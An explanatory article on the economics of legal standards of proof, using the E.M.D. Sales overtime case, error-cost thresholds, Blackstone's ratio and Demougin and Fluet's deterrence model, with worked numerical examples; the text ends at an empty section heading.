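# The optimal standard of proof and whether preponderance of the evidence is efficient

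## Producing evidence, persuading, and the threshold of proof

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker acts on a disputed claim. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, criminal courts convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while civil courts, which hear private disputes over injuries, contracts or wages, usually require only that the claim be more likely true than not. Lawyers call the civil standard preponderance of the evidence, or the balance of probabilities. Since the 1960s, economists and legal scholars have debated whether it is efficient, meaning that no other threshold would leave society better off, counting both the harm that sanctions deter and the harmless conduct that people give up for fear of a mistaken sanction. The question of where to set the threshold also arises outside the courtroom, such as when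 a doctor decides on surgery from an imperfect test or a regulator decides whether an AI system is safe enough to release.

The phrase "burden of proof" has several meanings, and the argument about efficiency mostly concerns one of them. In an 1890 article, James Bradley Thayer, an American scholar of evidence law, separated the duty to bring evidence from the risk of losing if the evidence fails to convince. Louis Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, calls the article the classic statement of the distinction. Usage still varied a century later. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, use the phrase for the duty to bring evidence, whereas Kaplow notes a modern trend towards using it only for the risk of failing to persuade.

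### One overtime case, three questions

In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case in which several employees of a food distributor in the Washington, D.C., area had sued for unpaid overtime. The employees managed inventory and took orders at grocery stores. E.M.D. did not deny that they had worked more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay. It argued that they were "outside salesmen", people who mainly make sales and regularly work away from the employer's premises, whom the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 exempts from overtime pay. Under the Act, the employer has to show that an exemption applies, so the defendant bore the burden of proof on the only point in dispute.

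Suppose nobody at trial offers a schedule, an order form or a witness to show what the representatives did all day. The company then loses, because it has the burden of production. To avoid this, it must produce enough evidence to support a reasonable decision. Nance, in *The Burdens of Proof*, describes the court as checking whether the evidence is good enough to warrant a determination by the trier of fact, meaning the jury, or the judge in a trial without one.

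If the company meets that requirement, the representatives answer with their own evidence, and the judge is still undecided, the party with the burden of persuasion loses. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, calls this burden the risk of indecision. He adds that a rule of proof must also define "undecided", because the same evidence may convince a judge under a low threshold but not under a high one.

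The Supreme Court had to decide which standard of proof applied. The trial judge had found that the representatives mostly carried out sales that others had already made, and that the company had failed to prove the exemption by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than preponderance. The federal appeals court for the region affirmed, following its own precedent, though every other federal appeals court to address the issue had applied preponderance. The Supreme Court unanimously held that preponderance was the right standard and sent the case back, leaving open whether the company would lose under that standard too. The company still had to prove the exemption, but its proof no longer had to be as strong.

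The threshold of proof does not by itself determine who must bring evidence, as Hay and Spier show with a counterexample. A claimant who needs more than 50% would lose when neither side produces evidence if silence left the court at even odds, but silence can itself be informative. To apply their counterexample to the overtime case, suppose both sides hold a record that settles beyond doubt what the representatives did, both know its contents, and both expect the judge to rule for the representatives if no one produces it. The judge knows all this but has not seen the record. If it showed the representatives selling, the company would have produced it. The judge can therefore infer from the company's silence that it owed overtime, whether the threshold is 1% or 99%.

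What should decide the burden of production, in their model, is cost. The party who bears it presents the evidence only when the evidence is favourable, and the other party saves the expense and stays silent. A court that wants to spend as little as possible should then give the burden to the company if

(probability that the exemption applies) × (company's cost of showing it) < (probability that it does not) × (representatives' cost of showing that).

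An employer who keeps the schedules and order records can usually present them cheaply, which favours placing the burden on the employer. The representatives in *E.M.D. Sales* argued that the employer's control of the evidence was also a reason to raise the threshold of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument, pointing out that employers also hold most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where preponderance applies. On Hay and Spier's analysis, the representatives' argument supported making the employer produce the evidence, but not requiring that evidence to be more convincing.

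### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

To apply a threshold such as "more likely than not", a court has to turn the evidence into a probability. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1.

In the literature on proof the decision-maker tries to tell a harmful act from a benign one that looks like it. Here the harmful act is withholding overtime from workers who are entitled to it, and the benign act is paying no overtime to genuine outside salesmen. The prior, or base rate, is the probability that the act is harmful before anyone considers the evidence in the case. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the act was harmful than if it was benign. The posterior is the probability that the act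 was harmful once the court has combined the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, a work schedule consisting mostly of shelf-stocking turns up in 60% of the cases in which the employer owed overtime and in 20% of those in which it did not. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. If the prior probability that the employer owed overtime is 10%, the schedule raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, and the posterior probability is 25%. If the prior is 50%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the posterior is 75%.

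The same result is easier to see by counting cases. Among 1,000 lawsuits with a 10% prior, 100 employers owed overtime, and 60 of those cases contain the schedule. So do 180 of the 900 cases in which the employer owed nothing. A judge who sees such a schedule therefore has one of 240 cases, and the employer owed overtime in 60 of them.

The schedule is equally informative in both examples, yet under preponderance the representatives would win in one and lose in the other. Kaplow gives a starker example, in which 200 harmful acts and 25 benign ones come before a tribunal, and a piece of evidence appears in 2% of the harmful cases and 8% of the benign ones. The evidence is four times as likely to appear in a benign case, but it will appear in 4 harmful cases and only 2 benign ones. The act before the tribunal is therefore probably harmful, and a court that applies preponderance strictly imposes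 liability. The relevant frequencies are those among the cases that reach the tribunal, not those in the population at large. American courts have reasoned this way about predatory pricing, where a firm allegedly cuts prices to drive out a rival. They ask for strong proof, largely on the ground that most such suits challenge legitimate competition.

Whether a court should use the prior at all is contested, and common-law rules of evidence often exclude such information. The arithmetic only describes what "more likely than not" means for a court that considers all the information.

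### The legal standards

American law has three familiar standards of proof. Preponderance of the evidence, the default in civil cases, requires a probability above 50%. The U.S. Supreme Court defends it as splitting the risk of error roughly equally between the parties, which is close to an older economic argument that a mistake does about the same harm in either direction. Clear and convincing evidence is the intermediate standard. The Court lists the main circumstances in which a civil case requires more than a preponderance. A statute may require a higher standard, or the Constitution may, as when a state wants to commit someone to a psychiatric institution or end a parent's rights over a child. In rare cases, a higher standard may also apply because the government seeks unusually coercive action against an individual, such as taking away their citizenship. Criminal convictions require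 proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Commentators roughly equate the intermediate standard with 75% and the criminal standard with 95%, though judges and jurors give varying figures when asked. A threshold t corresponds to odds of t/(1 − t), so a posterior of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. Dividing those odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio the evidence must supply. The requirements for a party who has to prove the harmful act are as follows.

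| Standard | Loose figure | Odds | Ratio needed, 10% prior | Ratio needed, 50% prior | Ratio needed, 90% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 50% | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 3 | 27 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 95% | 19 | 171 | 19 | 2.1 |

Meeting the preponderance standard from a 10% prior takes stronger evidence than meeting the criminal standard from a 90% prior. A standard defined by the posterior probability therefore does not by itself determine how strong the evidence has to be, and much of Kaplow's later criticism relies on this point.

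Many lawyers resist putting a number on reasonable doubt, and most American courts discourage judges from trying. Drawing on the statistician Leonard Savage's work on consistent choice, Kaplow argues that judges implicitly use a number anyway. In a series of cases identical except for the probability that the defendant did it, a consistent judge who imposes liability at one probability must impose it at every higher one, and if the judge exonerates at some lower probability, he or she must also exonerate at everything below that. Further cases in between narrow the gap until a single cut-off remains. The argument does not show that judges know their own cut-off, or that it stays the same when the stakes change.

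Courts in the civil-law tradition, the codified legal systems of continental Europe, do not apply clearly distinct standards in criminal and civil disputes. In both, the judge should reach an inner conviction (*intime conviction*). *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* (Demougin and Fluet, 2004) describes this as a higher degree of certainty than preponderance, sometimes akin to the criminal standard, so a plaintiff who wins in a common-law court could well lose on the same evidence in a civil-law one. It quotes an encyclopaedia entry in which the required probability approaches certitude, but calls that opinion arguably extreme. Kaplow is more cautious, since a standard framed as a state of belief is hard to place on a probability scale.

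The continental standard is also vaguer. Demougin and Fluet draw on a 2002 comparison by the legal scholars Emily Sherwin and Kevin Clermont, who found that civil-law systems seldom spell out their standard and thought that judges probably apply it unevenly. Judges in those systems also shift the burden of proof between the parties more readily, depending on who has access to the proof or whose story is less likely. Sherwin and Clermont's preferred explanation for the high standard was that it gives judgments legitimacy, because they look more authoritative if courts appear to accept only what is certain.

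### Moving the burden and moving the threshold

Shifting the burden of persuasion is to a large extent the same reform as changing the threshold. Under the rule that the trial judge applied to E.M.D., with clear and convincing evidence put at 75%, the company wins if the probability that its representatives were exempt is above 75%. The representatives therefore win if the probability that the company owed them overtime is at least 25%. A court could reach practically the same judgments by placing the burden on the representatives and requiring them to show a probability above 25%. In general, a threshold of t on one party is equivalent to a threshold of 1 − t on the other.

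Before *E.M.D. Sales*, the regional rule let workers recover even when the court thought their claim was up to three times more likely to be false than true. Requiring the company to prove its defense by a preponderance of the evidence raises the workers' implicit threshold to 50%, almost exactly where it would be if they carried the burden themselves.

Demougin and Fluet state the equivalence for likelihoods, in a model of accidents where a court must decide whether an injurer took care. If the victim bears the burden, the injurer is liable only when the evidence is more than k times as likely under carelessness as under care. If the injurer bears it, the injurer escapes liability only when the evidence is more than k times as likely under care as under carelessness. Neither comparison takes into account how many injurers are careful in general. A standard of k on the victim has the same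 effect as a standard of 1/k on the injurer. At k = 1, which they interpret as preponderance, the two rules coincide, so who bears the burden does not affect deterrence.

When the threshold of proof is not close to 50%, which party bears the burden matters a great deal, provided the threshold stays the same when the burden shifts. With a threshold of 95%, the party bearing the burden loses every case in which the probability is between 5% and 95%. Civil-law judges who require near certainty and also decide case by case who bears the burden therefore have more power over outcomes through that decision than a common-law judge applying preponderance could have.

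The equivalence fails when the evidence lands exactly on the threshold. With a 10% prior, the invented work schedule puts the probability that the company owed overtime at exactly 25%. The representatives therefore win if the company must show a probability above 75% that it owed nothing, but lose if they must show a probability above 25% that it owed overtime.

How often exact ties occur depends on the evidence. If its strength varies continuously, a tie has probability zero; Kaplow compares it to glancing at a watch at noon, to the billionth of a second. Demougin and Fluet note that ties can have a positive probability when the evidence has several dimensions. They find that moving the burden then changes the rates of false positives (liability for the careful) and false negatives (exoneration of the careless), but still doesn't affect deterrence.

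Lawyers nevertheless litigate over who should win ties. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) concerned a "true doubt" rule, under which people claiming benefits for black lung disease or for injuries in harbour work won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. Kaplow suggests that such a rule could matter in practice because people may perceive a range of close cases as ties. If a judge treats any probability between 45% and 55% as too close to call, a plaintiff with the burden of proof needs 55% to win, but only 45% if the defendant has the burden. Moving the burden would then change the outcome of every case in that range.

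By convention, the defendant usually wins when the evidence is evenly balanced. Page reports two reasons for this. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, argues that a mistake in the plaintiff's favour carries the extra cost of collecting the judgment. The more traditional view is that whoever wants to change the status quo should bear the risk of failing to persuade. These reasons are strong enough to settle ties, but not to justify a threshold far from 50%.

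The other exception arises when neither side produces evidence. The party who pleads a fact ordinarily starts with the burdens of both production and persuasion, so a reform that moves one is likely to move the other. Under the rule in *E.M.D. Sales*, a company that offers no evidence about its representatives' work loses the exemption. If the representatives instead had both burdens, with a threshold of 25%, they would lose when neither side produced evidence, even though the two rules would agree in nearly every case in which the court had heard evidence.

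## The threshold as a ratio of error costs, 1968 to 1996

In 1968 John Kaplan, an American law professor (not the Louis Kaplow of the previous section), proposed deriving the threshold of proof from the harm done by mistaken verdicts. Jurors never know for certain what happened, so any verdict may be wrong. Kaplan argued that they should choose a verdict by considering how bad each possible mistake would be and how likely it is. Alan Cullison published much the same model a year later, and many writers on evidence adopted it.

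### Deriving the rule

Let p be the posterior probability that the act was harmful. If the court finds liability, it makes a false positive with probability 1 − p. If it exonerates, it makes a false negative with probability p. Finding liability therefore has the lower expected cost when

p × C(false negative) > (1 − p) × C(false positive),

where C is the cost of each error. Solving for p gives the threshold:

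p > C(false positive) / [C(false positive) + C(false negative)].

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, lecture notes from a 2012 philosophy of law course, states the same rule in terms of the "disutility" of convicting an innocent person and of acquitting a guilty one.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The court should find liability when the posterior odds exceed C(false positive)/C(false negative). Equal costs give odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the odds must exceed 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Conversely, a threshold of 75% implies that a false positive is three times as bad, and one of 95% implies that it is 19 times as bad. Under the regional rule that the Supreme Court rejected in *E.M.D. Sales*, workers could win even if the probability that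 they were owed overtime was only 25%. On Kaplan's account, that makes sense only if wrongly denying overtime is three times as bad as wrongly awarding it.

The cost of an error in this model is the difference in value between the correct outcome and the mistaken one in the same case. Laurence Tribe, a legal scholar who became the model's best-known critic, showed in 1971 how a juror might assign these values. Suppose the juror considers convicting a guilty defendant the best outcome, worth 1, and convicting an innocent one the worst, worth 0. To value acquitting an innocent defendant, the juror compares it with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If a two-thirds chance of the best outcome is exactly as attractive as the certain acquittal, the acquittal is worth 2/3. Suppose that acquitting a guilty defendant is worth 1/2 by the same method. A false positive then costs 2/3 − 0 =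 2/3 and a false negative costs 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The juror should therefore convict if the probability of guilt is above 4/7, or about 57%, despite ranking the conviction of an innocent defendant as the worst outcome.

### Why 50% minimises the number of errors

When both errors cost the same, minimising their expected cost is the same as minimising their expected number. In any case, the court's two possible verdicts have probabilities p and 1 − p of being wrong, and a 50% threshold always selects the verdict less likely to be wrong. In *Second-Order Proof Rules*, Pardo (2009) takes a short version of this proof from fellow evidence scholar Alex Stein, who counts every error as one fixed unit of loss.

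In an invented caseload of 300 lawsuits, the posterior is 30% in 100 cases, 60% in another 100 and 90% in the remaining 100. The expected errors at four thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold | False positives | False negatives | All errors | Total cost if a false positive is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 120 | 0 | 120 | 360 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 80 | 180 |
| 75% | 10 | 90 | 100 | 120 |
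| 95% | 0 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% prevents 40 mistaken judgments against defendants but causes 60 more plaintiffs who deserved to win to lose. The change increases total harm if the two errors are equally serious, but reduces it if a mistaken judgment against a defendant is three times as bad as a deserving plaintiff's loss.

The proof holds only if the posterior is correct. Pardo points out that poor or one-sided evidence changes the number and type of errors, as does a judge or jury that misreads good evidence. The court must also use the prior. In the earlier work-schedule example with a 10% prior, a court that uses the prior never finds liability, because even the schedule does not raise the probability above 50%. In 1,000 lawsuits, it makes 100 errors, one for each employer that owed overtime. A court that ignores the prior, and finds liability whenever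 the evidence is more likely if the employer owed overtime than if it did not, makes 180 false positives and 40 false negatives, or 220 errors.

Since common-law rules of evidence often exclude priors, Demougin and Fluet conclude that the common-law standard does not minimise expected error, contrary to what legal scholars usually claim. They defend it by its effect on incentives instead. Richard Posner's position has the same problem. He justifies preponderance by the cost of errors, but *On Rational Jurisprudence* (Dale 2022) reports that he also wants judges and jurors to begin each case with prior odds of 1 to 1. With that prior, the court finds liability whenever the schedule appears, and makes all 220 errors. Starting from even odds does little harm if about half of the claims that reach trial are sound, but it can do a lot of harm when the real proportion is far from half.

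### Are the two errors equally costly?

The idea of comparing errors predates 1968. In 1961 V.C. Ball, whom Kaplow quotes, asked whether civil courts had any basis for treating one kind of mistake as worse than the other, and so accepting more mistakes overall to make fewer of the worse kind. Ball thought most courts had said they did not.

Justice Harlan soon cited Kaplan in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970). A 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a pocketbook faced up to six years in confinement. The juvenile court judge acknowledged that the evidence convinced him by a preponderance but not beyond a reasonable doubt, and the Supreme Court held that the Constitution required the stricter standard. Harlan wrote that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors. He argued that convicting an innocent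 man is far worse than letting a guilty one go free, whereas in a private suit for money a mistaken verdict for the defendant is "no more serious in general" than one for the plaintiff.

Harlan did not explain why the civil errors should be equal, but the MIT notes suggest a possible reason. After an accident, somebody has to bear the loss, and a court that refuses compensation leaves it with the victim, whereas a criminal court can decline to punish anyone. Either mistake in a civil suit leaves the same sum with the wrong party. The errors are therefore equal if a dollar matters as much to one side as to the other, but several thousand dollars of unpaid overtime may well matter more to a sales representative than to a food distributor.

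In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) instead explained that a preponderance is enough in private disputes over money because society has only a "minimal concern with the outcome." Texas wanted to commit a man to a mental hospital indefinitely, and here the Court did compare the two errors. It rejected preponderance because a mistaken commitment could injure the individual far more than a mistaken release would harm the state. But doctors and relatives would have further chances to correct a mistaken commitment, and releasing someone who needed treatment would hurt that person too. The Court therefore chose the intermediate standard.

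Burger also doubted that psychiatric evidence could ever meet the criminal standard. This reason for a lower standard does not fit Kaplan's formula, in which weak evidence affects the posterior probability but not the threshold. Difficulty of proof can justify a lower threshold only if the resulting false negatives are harmful, and the formula already counts that harm.

Kaplow finds the idea of minimal concern hard to square with having civil courts at all. It also would not establish that the errors are equally bad, since one small cost can still be several times another. He similarly argues that high stakes in criminal trials do not by themselves call for a high threshold, because they also make it worse to acquit the guilty, and multiplying both costs by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

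Posner's more modest defence is that in the typical civil trial there is no basis for supposing that false positives cost more on average than false negatives. This is a reasonable argument for using 50% when nothing is known about the costs, but it no longer holds for a class of cases once someone shows that the costs differ there. Kaplow suspects that much of the appeal of 50% comes from its being a focal point, the only obvious choice between 0% and 100%.

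### Tribe's objections

Tribe doubted that a mistaken conviction has a fixed cost. Lynching an innocent man is worse than convicting him by mistake after a fair trial, and convicting someone the jury thought 58% likely to be guilty may be worse than convicting someone whose guilt seemed almost certain. If the cost of an error changes with the probability the jury assigns to guilt, Tribe argued, there may be no single threshold above which conviction is always the better choice.

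Michael DeKay answered this point in 1996 for costs that vary linearly with the posterior. The advantage of conviction over acquittal is then a quadratic function of the posterior, negative when the defendant is certainly innocent and positive when the defendant is certainly guilty. Such a function crosses zero exactly once between those extremes, so there is still a single threshold. If the posterior affects both costs equally strongly, Kaplan's formula gives that threshold when each cost is set at its highest value.

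Tribe also objected that Kaplan left the choice of threshold to the juror. According to the MIT notes, Kaplan expected the necessary probability to vary with the crime and even with the defendant. A juror might then demand less proof against a man with a long criminal record, thinking that a mistaken conviction would do him little harm. Kaplan approved of keeping criminal records from jurors but wanted them to know about mandatory minimum sentences, which the notes describe as inconsistent. Tribe added that a juror who hopes the accused is guilty may let that hope influence how they read the evidence and what threshold they choose. He wanted lawmakers to set the standard for the trial system as a whole. American law takes this approach. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which Pardo quotes, the Supreme Court said that the standard must be "calibrated in advance".

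A lawmaker, however, needs information that Kaplan's formula leaves out: how many innocent people come to trial, how easily the state can make them look guilty, how many crimes a different standard would prevent, and how much it would increase people's fear of a false conviction. Tribe complained that this information could not affect the formula, because it starts from the value of each outcome in a single trial.

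He sketched an alternative in which the lawmaker first estimates which combinations of correct and mistaken convictions are achievable, and then chooses among them. For example, starting from a system that convicts 60% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent, a lawmaker might be willing to convict 1.5% of the innocent in order to convict 65% of the guilty, and 2% to convict 70%. The best achievable combination might be convicting 80% of the guilty and 1.2% of the innocent. The standard of proof would be one of several means of reaching that combination, along with presumptions and rules about which evidence to admit.

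Tribe also worried that this method might give crime rates too much weight, because they are easier to measure than the fear of a false conviction. He added that a community that openly agreed to convict 12 of every 1,000 innocent defendants in order to convict 800 of every 1,000 guilty ones would find it hard to insist that it never deliberately sacrifices the innocent. In his view, trials sort the guilty from the innocent and also express respect for the accused. He thought this concern applied most strongly to criminal cases, so it is a weaker objection to using the formula in ordinary disputes over money.

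### Blackstone's ratio

The best-known statement about the relative seriousness of errors comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many later writers put his ratio into the formula and obtained a threshold of about 91%. Some also assumed that a court using this threshold would acquit ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicted.

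DeKay showed that the same threshold can produce very different ratios of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. Suppose the threshold for conviction is 91% and 100 defendants come to trial, each 90% likely to be guilty. The court acquits them all, with 90 expected wrongful acquittals and no wrongful convictions. If each is instead 95% likely to be guilty, the court convicts them all, with five expected wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals. The relative cost of the two errors is the same in both cases. The actual ratio of errors depends on how many defendants are guilty and on how well juries can tell them apart from the innocent.

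Forcing the errors into a ratio of ten to one would make matters worse even by Blackstone's own weights. In the group with a 95% probability of guilt, the court would have to acquit about 34 of the 100 defendants, though nothing distinguishes them from the rest. The expected result is about 33 wrongful acquittals and 3.3 wrongful convictions. If each wrongful conviction counts as ten wrongful acquittals, the total is about 66, compared with 50 if the court convicts everyone. DeKay therefore blamed the wish for a particular ratio of errors, not probability thresholds themselves.

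His distinction also clarifies what Harlan meant in *Winship*. Tribe read Harlan as wanting wrongful acquittals to outnumber wrongful convictions, and objected that a standard well below near certainty might achieve that. DeKay read Harlan as making only two claims, neither of which requires any particular number of mistakes: a higher standard shifts the balance of errors towards wrongful acquittals, and the choice of standard should depend on how bad each error is.

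Blackstone's ratio has remained in use as an estimate of relative cost. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi collect judges' statements of the ratio from the federal courts and all fifty states, and propose using them to calculate a percentage that judges would give to jurors. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) rejects the ratio as a way of setting the standard. It compares an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of someone whom a court wrongly acquitted. Unlike a count of errors at trial, this comparison includes what happens after a wrongful acquittal.

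### When the standard changes the evidence

Kaplan's model simplifies by treating the evidence as given. Later economic models by Daniel Rubinfeld and David Sappington (1987), Thomas Miceli (1990) and Michael Davis (1994) instead let the standard of proof affect the effort the parties put into a case or the choices a prosecutor makes.

An invented example shows why the effort to gather evidence matters. In each of 100 lawsuits, the evidence puts the probability of liability at 60%. A laboratory test would settle each case, but only the plaintiff can order it, and neither side knows what it will show. Under preponderance, plaintiffs win without the test and have no reason to pay for it, so the court makes 40 errors. Under a 75% threshold, they lose without the test, so they will order it if enough money is at stake, and the court then makes no errors. The higher threshold is better whenever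 100 tests cost less than 40 errors, even though the two kinds of error are equally bad. Kaplan's formula would give a threshold of 50% because it takes the evidence as fixed.

A prosecutor's response can also affect the number of errors. If convictions become harder to obtain, a prosecutor may drop weak cases, investigate more thoroughly or offer a lighter sentence in exchange for a guilty plea. Each response changes which defendants come to trial and how strong the evidence against them is. Most cases end before a verdict. According to the MIT notes, guilty pleas account for 95% of American criminal convictions and settlements for 97% of civil cases. The threshold affects those cases mainly through what each side expects to happen at trial.

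These models add the cost of preparing a case to the cost of errors, but like Kaplan, they take the cost of each error as given. For the overtime dispute, the analyst would supply one figure for letting an employer keep wages it owed and another for making it pay wages it did not owe. Those figures would stay the same at every threshold, even if a lower threshold led more employers to pay overtime. Kaplow later objected that the costs depend on how people behave when they anticipate the court's decisions.

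## The deterrence case for preponderance, 2000 to 2008

In a series of papers, the economists Dominique Demougin and Claude Fluet asked which standard of proof gives people the strongest incentive to take care. They concluded that it is preponderance, provided the court ignores how careful people generally are. *Preponderance of the Evidence* (2000) argues this for cases in which information about the defendant's behaviour is costly to produce. Its revision, *Preponderance of Evidence* (2002), shows that preponderance gives the strongest incentive even when the two sides have unequal access to the evidence and may distort it.

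### Deterrence as a gap between two probabilities

*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet 2007, published in a journal in 2008) sets out the model in its simplest form. An injurer, such as a surgeon, chooses between high and low care. High care does no harm. Low care causes the patient a loss of L but saves the surgeon time or money worth c, which varies between operations and is known only to the surgeon. High care is better for society whenever c is less than L. If courts could see how each surgeon had behaved and made every careless one pay L, surgeons would take high care in exactly those cases.

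In practice the court sees only evidence, such as medical records, expert opinion and the patient's later state of health. A patient may do badly after faultless surgery, so this evidence is imperfect. The court has to decide which evidence is enough for liability, and it cannot award more than L. A careless surgeon therefore expects to pay L × P(liable | low care), and a careful one L × P(liable | high care). Taking care is the cheaper choice when

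c < L × [P(liable | low care) − P(liable | high care)].

Demougin and Fluet call the difference in brackets deterrence. It measures how much choosing low care instead of high care raises the probability of liability, and it can reach 1 only if the evidence always reveals the truth. With imperfect evidence it is lower, so some surgeons skip precautions that would have cost less than the harm. In this model, no rule can make surgeons too careful, so the best rule is the one with the greatest deterrence.

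This rule is a form of preponderance. Each piece of evidence x on which the court imposes liability adds P(x | low care) − P(x | high care) to deterrence, so deterrence is greatest when the court imposes liability on every x for which this difference is positive and on no x for which it is negative. The difference is positive exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1, meaning that the evidence is more probable under low care than under high care. Evidence that is equally probable under both does not affect deterrence. Demougin and Fluet let the defendant win in that case, which amounts to giving the plaintiff the burden of persuasion.

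In an invented example, the evidence comes in four grades, from the most damaging to the surgeon to the least.

| Evidence | Probability under low care | Probability under high care | Likelihood ratio | Difference | Deterrence if liability covers this grade and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade one | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| Grade two | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
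| Grade three | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| Grade four | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.22 | −0.35 | 0 |

If the patient's loss is $100,000, surgeons take care when it costs them less than $40,000 if only grade one leads to liability, less than $50,000 if grades one and two do, and less than $35,000 if grade three does as well. Adding grade two raises a careful surgeon's risk of liability from 5% to 25%, but it raises a careless surgeon's risk by more, from 45% to 75%. Adding grade three raises the careful surgeon's risk by another 30 percentage points and the careless surgeon's by only 15. Taking care then reduces the risk of liability by less, so some surgeons stop doing it. If grade four also leads to liability, surgeons pay whether or not they were careful, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to take care.

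The argument depends on the cap on damages, because a court that could award more than the loss could make up for weak evidence with a larger award. With deterrence of 0.50, an award of $200,000 would induce care whenever care is worth its cost, while deterrence of 0.40 would require $250,000. Courts often lack this option. Deffains and Fluet (2012) mention injurers who cannot afford to pay in full, and legal limits on damages, which are common for environmental harm and non-financial losses.

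Demougin and Fluet also defend their rule for courts that can award punitive damages, because it needs the smallest award to induce the right amount of care. They add in a note that large awards make it more expensive to become a physician. In the example with four grades, however, the rule with the smaller award costs careful surgeons four times as much. A careful surgeon expects to pay 25% of $200,000, or $50,000, when liability covers grades one and two, but only 5% of $250,000, or $12,500, when it covers grade one alone. The higher expected cost could drive more careful surgeons out of practice, an effect that Kaplow later called chilling and made central to his own theory.

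In this version of the model, careful surgeons never harm anyone. In their paper on judicial error, Demougin and Fluet instead assume that careful people also cause accidents, though less often than careless ones, so an accident is itself evidence of carelessness. The court should then multiply the likelihood ratio of the other evidence by the ratio of the two accident rates. If accidents happen in 3% of careless operations and 1% of careful ones, the ratios for the four grades triple to 27, 4.5, 1.5 and 0.67, and liability should extend to grade three.

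If carelessness made accidents five times as likely, even grade four would have a ratio above 1. Every surgeon whose patient had an accident would then pay damages regardless of how careful they had been, as under strict liability. Demougin and Fluet prove that a negligence rule can deter better than strict liability only if some evidence could make high care look more probable than low care even after an accident.

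### Keeping the prior out of court

The proof uses the probability of the evidence under each level of care, but not the share of surgeons who are careful. A court that took this share into account would usually weaken deterrence. Suppose 80% of surgeons are careful, so the prior odds of low care are 1 to 4. The posterior probability of low care is 69% on grade one, 27% on grade two, 11% on grade three and 5% on grade four. A court that requires a posterior above 50% would impose liability only on grade one, which would reduce deterrence from 0.50 to 0.40.

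The same court would make the opposite mistake with a group in which 80% of surgeons are careless. The posterior probability of carelessness is then 97% on grade one, 86% on grade two and 67% on grade three. The court finds liability on all three, and deterrence falls to 0.35. Surgeons from the careful group can expect the court to excuse fairly damaging evidence, while those from the careless group will probably have to pay even if they take care. Both groups have less reason to be careful than if the court ignored group membership.

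Demougin and Fluet therefore want courts to start every case with prior odds of 1 to 1, whatever they know about people like the defendant. They call these priors "normative" because the priors describe how the court should reason, not how people behave. In their view, the exclusionary rules of the common law serve this purpose by keeping certain relevant information out of the trial. Courts generally refuse to hear that a defendant was negligent on other occasions, has a reputation for carelessness, or belongs to a group whose members tend to be careless. If sociologists found that female physicians were more often careful than male ones, Demougin and Fluet presume that a court would ignore the finding in a malpractice suit, although a court trying to minimise errors would have to use it.

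The same reasoning applies to an old puzzle about statistical evidence. Of the 1,000 people at a rock concert, 600 got in without paying, and no ticket stubs survive. A person picked at random is 60% likely to be a gatecrasher, yet most people would hesitate to make that person pay on this basis alone. On Demougin and Fluet's account, the court should disregard the 60% because it describes how the audience behaved in general. Those who paid and those who did not were equally likely to be at the concert, so evidence that a person was there has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the organiser loses.

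Ignoring the prior can lead to more mistakes, as in the work-schedule example, but here it also makes more people take care. Suppose that, of 1,000 surgeons, 800 could take care for less than $40,000, 40 for $40,000 to $50,000, and 160 for $50,000 to $100,000. The two rules then have the following expected results.

| | Posterior above 50% (grade one only) | Likelihood ratio above 1 (grades one and two) |
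|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Careful surgeons | 800 | 840 |
| Careful surgeons who have to pay | 40 | 210 |
| Careless surgeons who escape liability | 110 | 40 |
| All errors | 150 | 250 |

The likelihood rule makes 40 more surgeons careful but produces 170 more false positives. A surgeon who pays damages on grade-two evidence is about 78% likely to have been careful. If damages only transfer money, and it does not matter to social welfare who has it, the extra care is a gain with no offsetting loss. Someone who thinks it is wrong to make careful people pay will see this table as an argument against the rule.

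The table also shows that the two usual defences of preponderance support different rules. Finding liability when the posterior is above 50% minimises errors for a given population, while finding liability when the likelihood ratio is above 1 maximises deterrence. The two rules coincide when exactly half of the surgeons are careful, or when the evidence is strong enough that the prior makes no difference, but in general no single rule has both advantages.

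### Which rule is "preponderance"?

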